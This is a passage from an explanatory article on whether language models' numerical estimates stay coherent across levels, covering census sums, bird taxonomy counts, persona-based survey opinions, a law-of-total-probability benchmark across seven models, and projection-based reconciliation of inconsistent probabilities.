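Forecasters call this a top-down method, and they call adding up separate forecasts for the parts a bottom-up method. *11.2 Single level approaches*, from the OTexts forecasting textbook, describes a similar trade-off. Top-down forecasts are often reliable for the total but lose information about the individual parts. Bottom-up forecasts keep that information, but the parts can be noisy and harder to predict.

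Showing a model its own tract answer before asking about each block group separately did not make its answers more consistent. GPT-5.4 divided the tract total by about three regardless of the tract, so its block group estimates added up to a third less than the total when there were two block groups and to more than the total when there were five. Its coherence error doubled from 15.3% to 30.7%.

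### Counting bird species

Counts of species give a looser constraint. Biologists group species into genera, genera into families and families into orders, so a genus cannot contain more species than its family, or a family more than its order. In the forum post *A Calibration Benchmark for LLM Beliefs Across a Taxonomic Hierarchy*, DanRKAlex (2026) tested six models from OpenAI and Anthropic on bird groups. In each session, DanRKAlex asked a model for a median estimate of the number of species in one group, a low figure that the true number should fall below 10% of the time, and a high figure that it should fall below 90% of the time.

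Only two answers violated the order, both from Claude Haiku 4.5. Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini also sometimes treated a genus and its family as the same size. This can be correct, since some families contain only one genus, but the models' written reasoning showed that they had confused the two levels. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 did not make this mistake.

The low number of violations is weak evidence of coherence. If a model estimated 50 species for a genus and 250 for its family, the first figure could double and the second could halve, and the answers would still be in the right order. Asking about every genus in a family and comparing the sum with the family estimate would be a much stricter test, closer to the census study.

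The benchmark is also small, with 54 questions per model. DanRKAlex estimates that separating Sonnet 4.6 from Opus would take about a thousand. In an earlier account, *Testing whether LLMs know what they don't know*, Sonnet 5's answers were both coherent and right in 22 of 28 cases and Opus's in 19, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

GPT-4o had the lowest calibration error of the six models because it stated about the same confidence for every answer, and that confidence happened to match its overall accuracy. Matta and colleagues had earlier illustrated this problem with a constructed example.

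## Weighted averages: survey opinions of groups and of the whole population

Census populations can be added together, but opinion figures for groups must be weighted by each group's size, so a consistency test needs those sizes as well as the model's answers. The test matters to researchers who use language models in place of survey respondents. They often tell a model to answer as a particular kind of person, which is called persona prompting, and then combine the answers. If the combined result depends on how much detail they use to describe each person, the same model can produce different estimates of the same population's opinions.

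Li, Li and Qiu (2025), in *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man*, looked for this problem in language models' answers to two questions from the 2020 American National Election Studies (ANES), a survey of adult US citizens. One question is about when the law should permit abortion, and the other is about what the government should do about unauthorized immigrants. They tested a 2023 version of GPT-4 and three sizes of Llama 3.1, from 2024, all of which are now several generations old.

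### From two personas to 395

In each prompt, the researchers told the model that it was a US citizen with voting rights answering a survey in 2020. The most detailed prompts gave the person's sex, race, education and religion, in the 395 combinations that occur in the survey. Coarser prompts gave only the sex, or the sex and one or two of the other attributes. The researchers used the probability that the model assigned to each answer option as the share of the group choosing that option, instead of collecting many answers from each persona. They then combined the groups using the survey's weights.

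On abortion, the most common answer depended on which demographic details the prompts gave. When they gave at most sex, race and education, the most common answer from GPT-4 and the largest Llama was that a woman should always be able to obtain an abortion. When the prompts also gave religion, it became that the law should permit abortion only after rape or incest or when the woman's life is in danger. In the survey, before weighting, 50% of respondents chose "always" and 23% chose the restrictive option. The middle-sized Llama was slightly more consistent. The smallest Llama's answers were more widely spread but also shifted considerably.

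On immigration, the levels agreed better, largely because the models gave almost every group the same answer. The three larger models put more than 95% of the probability on one option for nearly all groups. If every group gets the same answer, the weighted average is that answer whatever the weights, so the model passes the test without representing any differences between groups. Li and colleagues warn against reading such agreement as a sign of good representation.

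In the survey, only 30% of the groups were that close to unanimous on immigration. Even this figure is probably too high, because the 6,475 respondents average 16 per group, and a group with a single respondent is always unanimous. The models' uniformity is therefore likely to be even less realistic than the survey suggests.

Some comparisons in the study are not strict tests of coherence. The researchers also asked the questions without a persona, but a chatbot's own answer about abortion is not an estimate of what Americans think. The comparison between the sex-only prompts and the detailed ones is sounder, because both describe US citizens in 2020. But the researchers left out people whose religion was "something else", so the detailed groups do not cover everyone included in "female". Leaving out a tenth of a population can change an average by at most ten points.

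### Answering with the most common opinion

Li and colleagues suggest that models answer with the most common opinion in whatever group the prompt describes. Suppose that a share pᵢ of a group holds opinion i, and the model gives that opinion with probability qᵢ. The chance that the model's answer matches a random member of the group is:

p₁ × q₁ + p₂ × q₂ + … + pₙ × qₙ

The rate at which a model's answers match people's opinions cannot exceed the share of people who hold the most common opinion, and the model reaches that maximum by always giving that opinion. A model trained to match people's opinions as often as possible would therefore never give a minority opinion.

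Such a model would also be incoherent, because the most common opinion in a population need not be the most common one in most of its groups. The following made-up figures, with only two possible answers, reproduce the reversal on abortion:

| Group | Share of population | True share choosing "always" | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religious | 55% | 45% | 0% |
| Not religious | 45% | 90% | 100% |
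| Everyone, asked directly | 100% | 65% | 100% |
| Everyone, rebuilt from the groups | 100% | 65% | 45% |

The model correctly identifies the majority answer in both groups and in the whole population. But when asked directly about the whole population, it says that everyone chooses "always", while its answers for the groups imply that most people do not.

The hypothesis is plausible for chatbots but doesn't follow from training on next-word prediction. That training penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that came next, so the average penalty is lowest when the model reproduces the proportions in the text. If 60% of writers express one view and 40% the other, a model that gives the views 60% and 40% has an average penalty of 0.67, while one that gives them 99% and 1% has an average penalty of 1.85. Later training on human preferences could make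 a model favour the most common view, but the study tested only models that had been through later training, so it cannot show which stage is responsible.

The study also uses this formula to measure accuracy, which makes one of its results hard to interpret. For women's views on abortion, GPT-4 scored about 0.5 when the prompt gave only the sex, and about 0.35 when the researchers rebuilt the figure from the most detailed groups. The lower score may not mean lower accuracy, because the formula can give a worse estimate a higher score. For the survey sample as a whole, a model that chose the answer "always" every time would score 0.50, while one that reproduced the survey's shares perfectly would score 0.33. In the made-up example, rebuilding the estimate from the groups lowers the score from 0.65 to 0.48, although it brings the estimate closer to the truth, from 35 points off to 20.

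The reversal on abortion is therefore good evidence that the levels contradict each other, but the fall in the score does not show that the detailed prompts gave a worse estimate. Li and colleagues note that rebuilding an answer from finer groups can restore some of the variety missing from direct answers.

### Splitting the population step by step

Wolf, Kleine Buening, Krause and Mendler-Dünner turned the comparison between levels into a general test in *Partition, Prompt, Aggregate*. They split a population into two groups, then split each group in two, and so on, forming a binary tree. They describe each group in a prompt and ask the model for an estimate. At each level, they multiply each group's estimate by its share of the population and add up the results. By the law of total probability, every level should give the same figure for the whole population.

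Suppose that a model estimates support for some policy, and that the tree splits adults by age and then by education. The model's answers, again made up, are:

| Group | Share of population | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| All adults | 100% | 60% |
| Under 50 | 60% | 64% |
| 50 or over | 40% | 46% |
| Under 50, degree | 24% | 70% |
| Under 50, no degree | 36% | 55% |
| 50 or over, degree | 12% | 50% |
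| 50 or over, no degree | 28% | 35% |

The two age groups imply 0.60 × 64% + 0.40 × 46% = 56.8% for all adults. The four smallest groups imply:

0.24 × 70% + 0.36 × 55% + 0.12 × 50% + 0.28 × 35% = 52.4%

The model has therefore given three figures for one quantity: 60%, 56.8% and 52.4%.

The tree also shows where the disagreement arises. The split by age has a residual of 3.2 points. The split by education has a residual of 3 points among people under 50, since their two subgroups imply 61%, and of 6.5 points among older people. Weighted by the size of the group being split, these residuals add up to the whole gap between the top and the bottom of the tree:

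3.2 + 0.60 × 3 + 0.40 × 6.5 = 7.6 points

Residuals with opposite signs would partly cancel in this sum. A test that compared only the top and bottom levels could therefore miss contradictions in between.

Wolf and colleagues found widespread violations across several problem domains and in frontier models of 2026, so the inconsistency is not limited to the older models that Li and colleagues tested. In persona prompting, which they studied in most depth, estimates rebuilt from finer groups often matched human data better than direct estimates for the whole population. This pattern, which they call the macro fallacy, persisted when they changed the tree or the quantity to estimate. Similarly, Shah and colleagues found that the sum of a model's estimates for census block groups was usually more accurate than its direct estimate for the tract.

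A technique that Wolf and colleagues call implicit prompting recovered part of the gain. They infer that models have relevant knowledge about groups but do not reliably use it when estimating a figure for the whole population.

### How the weights can mislead

A residual proves a model error only if the weights are correct, because wrong weights can make perfectly accurate answers appear inconsistent.

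Take a model that gives the same answers for the four smallest groups as before, but 52.4% for all adults. With the correct weights, its residual is zero. Now suppose that the researcher takes the weights from a sample with too many graduates, so that the four groups have shares of 36%, 24%, 20% and 20%. The rebuilt figure becomes:

0.36 × 70% + 0.24 × 55% + 0.20 × 50% + 0.20 × 35% = 55.4%

The model now seems to be incoherent by 3 points, but the entire gap comes from the weights. Samples like this are common. Before weighting, 48% of the ANES respondents had at least a bachelor's degree, well above the share among all US adults. This is one reason to use the survey's weights instead of raw counts.

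The wrong weights moved 20% of the population from one group to another, and the model's answers for the groups range from 35% to 70%. This error could have shifted the rebuilt figure by at most 20% of 35 points, or 7 points. A residual above 7 points would have shown a real contradiction even with the wrong weights. Wrong weights have little effect when the answers for the groups are close together.

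Even with correct weights, a failed test doesn't show what kind of mistake the model made. A model might give accurate estimates of each group's opinions but greatly overestimate the share of adults with degrees. Its direct answer of 55.4% would then be exactly consistent with its other estimates, and its only error would be about education. This model fails the test if the weights come from official statistics but passes if it supplies them itself. Potash's test takes the weights from the model too, so it measures only whether the model's estimates are consistent with each other. However, errors and noise in the weights then add to the residual.

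### Do models know more about groups than about the whole?

The macro fallacy would follow if models knew the opinions of groups well and combined them badly, but it can also arise in other ways. One is that the errors for different groups cancel out. Suppose that the model's answers for all groups are typically off by σ, that the errors are zero on average, and that any two of them have a correlation of ρ. With weights w₁, w₂ and so on, the typical error of the rebuilt figure is:

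σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ) × (w₁² + w₂² + …))

For the four groups in the example, the squared weights add up to 0.28. If each group answer is typically off by 10 points and the errors are independent, the rebuilt figure is typically off by only 5.3 points. A direct answer that is typically off by 10 points would look much worse, although the model's answers about the groups are no more accurate than its answer about the whole population.

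Errors that all the groups share do not cancel. A model that overstates support for a policy in every group will also overstate it in the total. With a correlation of 0.5 between the groups' errors, the typical error of the rebuilt figure is 8 points, and adding more groups could not bring it below 7.1. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a similar limit when rough numerical estimates from several small models are averaged. The share of the macro fallacy that averaging can explain therefore depends on how independent the groups' errors are.

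There is also direct evidence that models' knowledge of groups is poor. Ratto (2026), in *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, compared the answers of three leading models with ten surveys from the United States and Canada, on topics from health to crime. With persona prompting, the models' answers for groups were less accurate than giving every group the survey's average answer. The models exaggerated the differences between groups on some topics and understated them on others, and they rarely matched the surveys on which groups differed most. They were also less accurate about people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and about racial and ethnic minorities.

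Poor answers for groups can still produce a good total. Suppose that the four figures from the earlier example are the true ones, and that a model gets every group wrong by 20 points:

| Group | Share of population | True support | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50, degree | 24% | 70% | 50% |
| Under 50, no degree | 36% | 55% | 75% |
| 50 or over, degree | 12% | 50% | 30% |
| 50 or over, no degree | 28% | 35% | 55% |
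| All adults, rebuilt | 100% | 52.4% | 58.0% |

Giving every group the overall average of 52.4% would produce an average error of about 10 points, half the model's. The model also gets the direction of education's effect wrong. Yet the overall figure rebuilt from its group answers is off by only 5.6 points, closer than a direct answer of 60%. When the weights are right, the error in the total cannot exceed the weighted average of the group errors, so accurate group answers guarantee an accurate total, but the total can be accurate even when the group answers are not.

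Models may still contain useful information about groups, despite Ratto's result. The survey's average is a demanding standard, since a model has to estimate both the general level of opinion and the differences between groups. In the example about religion and abortion, the model correctly identified only the majority view in each group, which is much less informative than the actual shares, but its rebuilt estimate was still closer to the truth than its direct one.

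The weights can create the same advantage. If a model's direct answer is wrong because it misjudges how many people have degrees, a researcher who supplies the correct shares will get a more accurate figure by averaging the model's group estimates. The improvement then comes from population statistics that the direct prompt did not include. To distinguish this from a failure to use knowledge the model already has, the researcher could include the group sizes in the direct prompt, or compute the average using the model's own estimates of those sizes.

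The way researchers ask for the direct answer may also make it worse. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) cites a finding by Meister and colleagues that models describe the distribution of opinions in a group more accurately than they reproduce it by playing the group's members. A model that does badly when it plays "a US citizen" might do better if asked what percentage of US citizens hold each view. If so, part of the macro fallacy could be a weakness of persona prompting when the persona stands for the whole population.

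The partial success of implicit prompting is evidence for Wolf and colleagues' explanation. Averaging many separate answers cannot explain any improvement that implicit prompting makes to a single answer about the whole population. But implicit prompting recovers only part of the gain, so averaging and the weights may also contribute.

One way to test whether offsetting errors explain the gain from combining group estimates would be to split the population by something unrelated to the opinion, such as whether people were born on an odd or an even date. If estimates rebuilt from these groups improved as much as those rebuilt from age and education, knowledge about the groups could not explain the gain. Repeating the direct question and averaging the answers, as in the census study, would not settle the matter, because a model can make the same mistake about young graduates in every run, and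 that mistake can still offset a different one about older people.

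## Conditional rates when the condition must be inferred

In the survey tests, researchers could look up the weights, which were each group's share of the population. In many other problems, the weights must be inferred. Someone deciding how far to believe a newspaper report, for example, has to judge from the newspaper's record how likely it is to be careful, and allow for both possibilities. Potash's test of the law of total probability covers this case. A model reads a short set of records and must infer a hidden state from them, such as whether the source is careful. In separate conversations, it gives the probability of an event X, of each hidden state, and of X given each state.

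The idea comes from Scientist AI, a proposal to train a predictor towards this kind of agreement (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*). Potash examines how close current models come without such training.

### One item worked by hand

One item asks whether an invented textile plant will close by the end of the year. The records state that claims of this kind are true 30% of the time, and that 65% of sources are careful and the rest careless. Careful sources are right 85% of the time and careless ones 55%. Three sources have reported on the plant:

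| Source | Past reports that were right | Current report |
|---|---|---|
| Trokeil Staebras | none checked | will not close |
| The Vigoum Gazette | 1 of 3 | will not close |
| Braedrouth Triagiabraes | 5 of 5 | will close |

The hidden state is whether the Gazette is careful. A careful source would produce its record of one right and two wrong reports with probability 0.85 × 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.019, and a careless one with probability 0.55 × 0.45 × 0.45 = 0.111. Weighting these by 65% and 35% gives a 24% chance that the Gazette is careful. Its current report raises this to 25.8%, because the other evidence also makes closure less likely than not.

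Without the Gazette, the evidence puts the chance of closure at 42%, or odds of 0.73 to 1. If the Gazette is careful, its report divides those odds by 0.85 / 0.15 = 5.67, which leaves 11.4%. If it is careless, its report divides them by only 0.55 / 0.45 = 1.22, which leaves 37.4%. The answer to the direct question is therefore:

0.258 × 11.4% + 0.742 × 37.4% = 30.7%

Suppose that a model gets all four of these inputs right. When asked directly about the plant, however, it settles on the Gazette being careless, ignores the other possibility and answers 37.4%. Potash measures the residual in log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability p are log(p / (1 − p)):

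residual = log(0.374 / 0.626) − log(0.307 / 0.693) = −0.515 + 0.814 = +0.30

A positive residual means the direct answer is higher than the one the other answers imply. Near 50%, a residual of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. The log-odds scale gives more weight to differences near 0% and 100%, so a move from 1% to 2% counts about as much as one from 33% to 50%. Answers of exactly 0% or 100% would have infinite log-odds, so Potash treats anything below 1% as 1% and anything above 99% as 99%.

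### Four kinds of records

| Records | Hidden state |
|---|---|
| Reports from one to three sources, with their track records | Whether one source is careful |
| A log of inspections of a faulty machine | Which of three faults it has |
| A table of counts, such as batteries by production line, charging method and outcome | Which line a battery came from |
| Reports on the separate parts of a multi-step claim | Whether a linking part is true, or whether a source is careful |

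The multi-step claims come from HoVer, a collection of statements that a reader can check only by combining several facts. An example is the claim that the publisher based in a certain building publishes a certain author, whose books cover certain subjects. Gemini 3.8 Flash split the claims into parts and replaced every name with an invented one, so that models could not answer from memory. After further checks by Gemini and Claude, 849 of the 1,500 claims remained.

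A multi-step claim is true only if all its parts are. The whole claim has a probability of zero when the linking part is false, so the law of total probability reduces to the product rule. In the publisher item, the link has a 48.7% chance of being true, and the claim has a 93.9% chance if the link is true, so the claim's overall probability is about 46%.

Every kind of item except the count tables has two versions. The fully specified version states all the probabilities, so the model can calculate the answer. The verbal version uses phrases such as "usually" or "most sources are careful", which the model has to turn into its own numbers. Its answers should still be consistent with one another.

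Potash generated the records from known probabilities, so he could compute the exact answer to every question, including those on the verbal items. He kept only items whose correct answers for X and for the hidden states lay between 10% and 90%, because answers near the extremes leave little room for a contradiction. The hidden state also had to change the probability of X by at least 10 to 15 points. If it made no difference, a model could misjudge the source and still get the right average.

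### Telling noise from contradiction

On 60 items, Potash asked every question in three wordings, which began "What is the probability that", "How likely is it that" and "Estimate the probability that". He treats each residual as the sum of a lasting part, μ, which belongs to the item, and noise that changes with the wording. The two estimates are:

- rewording noise σ = √(average variance of an item's three residuals)
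- persistent residual = √(average of the squared item means − σ² / 3)

The subtraction is needed because the mean of three noisy residuals still contains a third of the noise variance. If the result under the root is negative, the persistent residual counts as zero. Two made-up models with two items each show how this works:

| | Residuals on item 1 | Residuals on item 2 | Rewording noise | Persistent residual |
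|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | +0.6, −0.5, −0.1 | −0.3, +0.5, −0.2 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Model B | +0.6, +0.5, +0.7 | −0.5, −0.3, −0.4 | 0.10 | 0.51 |

Model A's residuals average zero on both items. Model B's item means are +0.6 and −0.4, each with a variance of 0.01, which gives √(0.26 − 0.003) = 0.51. Averaging several answers to each question would help Model A but not Model B. Subtracting a fixed correction would not help Model B much, because its two errors have opposite signs and average only +0.1.

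The real models with persistent incoherence resemble Model B. In all of them except GLM 5.3, whose persistent residual is small, a bias shared by all items accounts for at most a sixth of the squared persistent residual, and the rest varies from item to item.

Each wording got only one answer, so the noise includes ordinary variation between runs. The wordings are also very similar. In every conditional question, the model must suppose that it has learned the hidden state from "a completely reliable check". A model that misread this sentence would do so in all three wordings, and the misreading would count as persistent incoherence. Bigger changes of wording can matter more, as they did when Li and colleagues tested Jev.

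### Seven models

| Model | Average residual, log-odds | Average residual, percentage points | Rewording noise | Persistent residual (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 1.5 | 0.16 | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.13) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 1.9 | 0.34 | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.14) |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 2.1 | 0.30 | 0.27 (0.10 to 0.40) |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 3.0 | 0.51 | 0.21 (0.00 to 0.32) |
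| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 3.5 | 0.50 | 0.28 (0.10 to 0.40) |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 4.9 | 0.53 | 0.11 (0.00 to 0.25) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 6.1 | 0.64 | 0.35 (0.15 to 0.48) |

The average residuals cover 90 items in a single wording. After a correction for the number of comparisons, GPT-6.1 Sol and Opus are significantly more coherent than Gemini, GLM and Haiku, but do not differ significantly from each other.

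The persistent residuals are estimated from less evidence, 83 sets of linked questions from 57 items, and their intervals are wide. For four models, including GPT-6.1 Sol at a very low level, the interval excludes zero. The estimate for Opus is exactly zero, but it is compatible with a true value as high as 0.14, so it does not show that Opus is more coherent than GPT-6.1 Sol.

The persistent residual can exceed the average residual because it is a root mean square, which gives large values more weight. DeepSeek's median residual is only 0.013. Its answers are almost perfectly consistent on most items and badly inconsistent on a few.

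Gemini and GLM have the same average residual and nearly the same noise, but Gemini's persistent residual is more than twice as large. If these estimates are accurate, averaging ten wordings of each question would cut the root-mean-square residual from 0.54 to 0.20 for GLM and from 0.57 to 0.32 for Gemini. More averaging could not bring Gemini's below 0.28. The two models would therefore perform similarly in a system that asks each question once, but Gemini would introduce more contradictions into one that combines many averaged answers.

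This contrast is less certain than it looks from the two estimates, because their intervals overlap between 0.10 and 0.25. The tie in the average residual also depends on the scale. In percentage points, GLM's average is larger than Gemini's, because more of Gemini's residuals come from answers near 0% or 100%.

### Where the contradictions arise

The table gives the average residual in log-odds for four of the models.

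| Items | GPT-6.1 Sol | Gemini 3.8 Flash | GLM 5.3 | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault logs, fully specified | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Source reports, fully specified | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Fault logs, verbal | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| Source reports, verbal | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| Multi-step claims, fully specified | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.38 |
| Multi-step claims, verbal | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.80 |

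The models solved the fully specified fault logs and source reports almost exactly, although the comparison includes only five items of each. Six of the seven models also stayed at or below 0.11 on the verbal fault logs, so turning words into numbers is not the main difficulty. Models had difficulty with multi-step claims even when the records stated every probability. DeepSeek's persistent residual was larger on fully specified items (0.36) than on verbal ones (0.19), though the intervals overlap.

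The models pass simpler checks on the same records. The probabilities they give to the hidden states typically sum to within 2 points of 100%, and rescaling them to sum to exactly 100% removes only a small part of the residuals. Potash concludes that the failures are specific to reasoning through a hidden state. But half the residuals on multi-step claims test only the product rule, so some of the failures may come from difficulty judging claims with several parts. Haiku's direct answers on the fully specified claims were too high by 0.22 on average relative to its other answers, which would happen if it overrated conjunctions. Gemini's direct answers on the verbal claims were too low by 0.32, so the models do not share one bias.

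On verbal items, a model might also interpret the same word differently from one question to the next. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) describes earlier research which found that language models assign a higher number to a phrase when it accompanies a statement they believe. If "usually" meant 80% to a model when it assumed the Gazette was careful and 70% when it did not, its answers could conflict even if it combined the numbers correctly. Potash did not ask the models what numbers they assigned to the words, so his results cannot show how often this happens.

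### Imposing a condition instead of observing it

The count tables test a different rule. In one item, a lab has records on 300 batteries, and its technicians chose which ones to charge slowly. The table shows how many kept more than 80% of their capacity.

| Production line | Slow charging | Fast charging |
|---|---|---|
| Older (162 batteries) | 110 of 139 (79%) | 3 of 23 (13%) |
| Newer (138 batteries) | 22 of 57 (39%) | 36 of 81 (44%) |

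Of the batteries that the technicians charged slowly, 132 of 196 kept their capacity, or 67.35%. But 71% of these came from the older line, which did better under slow charging, while the older line made only 54% of all the batteries. The question asks what would happen if someone picked a battery at random and charged it slowly whatever line it came from. Statisticians write this probability as P(y | do(x)), where "do" means that someone imposes the condition x. If the production line is the only thing that affected both the charging method and the outcome, the back-door adjustment gives the answer by weighting each line by its share of all batteries:

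0.54 × 79.1% + 0.46 × 38.6% = 60.5%

Five items of this kind gave each model ten residuals. Nearly all were close to zero, and the only two above 0.01 came from the battery item described earlier. DeepSeek answered 67.35%, the rate among batteries that happened to be charged slowly, although it gave the correct share for each line and the correct rate within each. Those figures imply 60.5%, so its residual was log(0.6735 / 0.3265) − log(0.605 / 0.395) = +0.30. GLM made the same mistake about fast charging, answering 37.5% where its own figures implied 27.5%. Each model's answer for the other charging method agreed with its own figures, so these look like slips rather than a lasting confusion between observing a charging method and imposing it.

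### Residuals as flags for wrong answers

Potash found that, within each model, larger residuals were associated with larger errors in the direct answer. The table covers 130 sets of linked questions per model, with errors measured in log-odds.

| Model | Rank correlation | Direct error, residual up to 0.1 | Direct error, residual above 0.5 | Error of the implied answer, residual above 0.5 | Cases above 0.5 |
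|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.12 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.65 | 1.19 | 4 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.75 | 1.09 | 16 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.57 | 0.24 | 1.15 | 1.03 | 20 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.49 | 0.41 | 1.68 | 1.25 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.55 | 0.21 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 26 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.89 | 1.41 | 32 |

Some of this relationship is arithmetic, because the combined error of the direct and implied answers must be at least as large as the residual. If the two errors were independent, normally distributed and equally large on average, the rank correlation between the residual and the direct error would be about 0.37 from arithmetic alone. All seven models have a higher correlation, but for Haiku the difference is well within the margin of error.

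The choice of items probably raises the correlations too. On verbal items, the correct answer depends on the hidden number behind each phrase. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) combines several studies of people and puts "usually" at 77%. If the hidden number were 85%, a model that used 77% would be off by 0.53 log-odds on that input however well it reasoned. Verbal items therefore have larger errors for a reason unrelated to coherence. They also have larger residuals, so pooling them with the fully specified items strengthens the correlations.

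Someone who only wants to know which answers to check has little need to know why the flag works, because direct answers with a residual above 0.5 had 2.2 to 4.8 times the average error of those with a residual of at most 0.1.

People's contradictions can serve the same purpose. Collins, Mandel and colleagues (2023), in *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, reanalysed an experiment in which 58 students judged related statements on 60 topics, for instance that Neil Armstrong was the first person on the moon, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that one of the two was. Giving more weight to coherent answers reduced the error of the group's average by up to 21%. The weighting worked better when the related statements were far apart in the questionnaire. Students who knew the answer stayed coherent anyway, while the others could no longer make their numbers match by remembering their earlier answers. Coherence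 on other topics was a much weaker guide to accuracy, so incoherence is better evidence about a particular answer than about the person who gave it.

Collins and colleagues warn that people who are certain of a wrong answer are coherent too. A language model can likewise have a small residual even when the same error runs through all its answers. For example, a model with the pull towards 50% described earlier turns every probability into 80% of its value plus 10 points. On the textile plant, it would answer 34.6% directly, and its other answers would imply 33.5%. The residual is 1 point, although both figures are about 3 to 4 points too high. Repeating the question would not reveal the error either. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) finds that models often give the same wrong answer every time, and that such errors do not become rarer in larger models.

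Among the cases with a residual above 0.5, Gemini's implied answers were closer to the truth than its direct ones 64% of the time, while Haiku's were closer only 28% of the time. DeepSeek's implied answers were also worse than its direct ones, mainly because it misjudged the hidden states. Across all cases, the implied answer was closer between 39% and 49% of the time, depending on the model.

This differs from the census and survey tests, where figures rebuilt from the parts were usually better. One likely reason is that every question here comes with the same records, so splitting the question adds no information. In the earlier tests, the sum of census estimates used the number of block groups, and the survey estimate used the true group sizes. Each extra question also gives the model another chance to make a mistake.

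### Reasoning length

The two most coherent models reasoned the least. GPT-6.1 Sol and Opus wrote about 400 and 500 tokens of reasoning per answer. Gemini, GLM and Grok wrote 4,400 to 7,200 and had larger residuals, while DeepSeek wrote 16,900 and was the third most coherent. These models differ in many other ways, and they ran at different effort settings. Grok ran at low effort to save money, and GLM and DeepSeek ran at high effort because they offer no medium setting.

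Comparing items within one model has a different problem, since a hard item can both lengthen the reasoning and increase the residual. Potash therefore compared the three wordings of each item, which happen to prompt different amounts of reasoning. The correlation between reasoning length and residual ranged from −0.08 to +0.13, and every model's interval included zero.

These differences in length arose by chance, and Potash did not compare any model's coherence across effort levels. A large increase in effort might still help. The census study did vary effort, and GPT-6.1 Sol's answers became more stable with more reasoning but did not add up any better.

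## Correcting inconsistent numbers after the model has answered

When separate answers conflict, software can adjust them to make them consistent without querying the model again. This is called reconciliation, and scaling the census estimates was a simple case of it. Projection, the form of reconciliation with the clearest guarantee, moves the answers to the nearest coherent set of numbers, usually the one with the smallest sum of squared changes.

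Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.6 to each of two outcomes, exactly one of which will occur. Coherent answers must add up to 1, and the nearest pair that does so is 0.5 and 0.5. If the true probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, projection has this effect:

| | First outcome | Second outcome | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| True probability | 0.6 | 0.4 | – |
| Model's answer | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.04 |
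| After projection | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.02 |

The total error halves, but the first answer, which was exactly right, is now off by 0.1. The calculation splits the correction equally because nothing in it indicates which answer was wrong.

### Why the total error cannot rise

We can treat the model's answers q, the nearest coherent set c and the true values t as points in space, since each is a list of numbers. The total squared error of the answers is then the squared distance from q to t.

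1. A mixture of two coherent sets is coherent. For example, halfway between (30%, 70%) and (50%, 50%) lies (40%, 60%), which also adds up to 100%. If the true values are coherent, so is every point on the straight line from c to t.
2. No coherent point is closer to q than c is, so a step from c towards t cannot bring us closer to q.
3. The lines from c to q and from c to t must therefore meet at an angle of at least 90°. At a smaller angle, a short step towards t would reduce the distance to q.
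4. In a triangle with an angle of at least 90°, the square of the side opposite that angle is at least the sum of the squares of the other two. Pythagoras's theorem is the case of exactly 90°.

This gives:

|c − t|² ≤ |q − t|² − |q − c|²

The error after projection is at most the error before it, minus the squared distance that the answers moved. Actual outcomes, coded 0 or 1, are coherent too, so projection improves the Brier score over the linked questions however events turn out.

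When the constraint is a fixed total, projection lowers the squared error by exactly the squared distance between the original and corrected answers, unless the correction pushes a probability to zero. For example, projecting 0.6 and 0.6 onto a total of 1 gives 0.5 and 0.5, which lowers the total squared error by 0.02 whether the truth is 0.6 and 0.4 or 0.9 and 0.1. Anyone can calculate this gain before learning anything about the events, so it is not evidence that the model had more information about them than its original answers suggested.

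Other ways of making numbers add up can increase the error. Suppose the answers are 90% and 30%. Dividing both by 1.2 gives 75% and 25%, and if the first outcome occurs, the total squared error rises from 0.10 to 0.125. Projection gives 80% and 20%, which lowers it to 0.08.

### Better scores without better calibration

The guarantee covers squared error but not calibration, which projection can make worse. This happens with Kato's calibrated forecaster from the discussion of stock returns, who is always right about an event but always answers 50% about its complement.

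If the event is going to happen, the model gives it 100% and its negation 50%, and projection changes these to 75% and 25%. If the event is not going to happen, the answers are 0% and 50%, and projection changes them to 25% and 75%. Projection halves the average Brier score, from 0.125 to 0.0625. But statements given 75% now always come true and those given 25% never do, so every probability is off by 25 points.

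This is possible because the Brier score combines three quantities:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

Calibration error here is the average squared gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate events that happen from those that don't. Uncertainty depends only on how common the events are. In Kato's example, calibration error rises from 0 to 0.0625, but resolution rises by twice as much, from 0.125 to 0.25.

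### Coherent parts, incoherent whole

*Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (Kotawala, 2026) applies projection to systems that divide a problem among several models. In one example, four models each answered a yes-or-no question about which category of company would have the largest stock market launch by a US AI startup in 2026. Each model was asked about a different category (infrastructure, model labs, applications or other). They gave probabilities of 39%, 73%, 67% and 71%, which add up to 250%.

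Each answer is coherent by itself, since any single probability between 0% and 100% is. The models had no information showing that the four categories covered every possibility. Kotawala also describes each answer as well calibrated, but the four average 62.5%, when exactly one of the four statements (25%) will be true. This example was the worst of 100, all of which broke the constraint to some degree.

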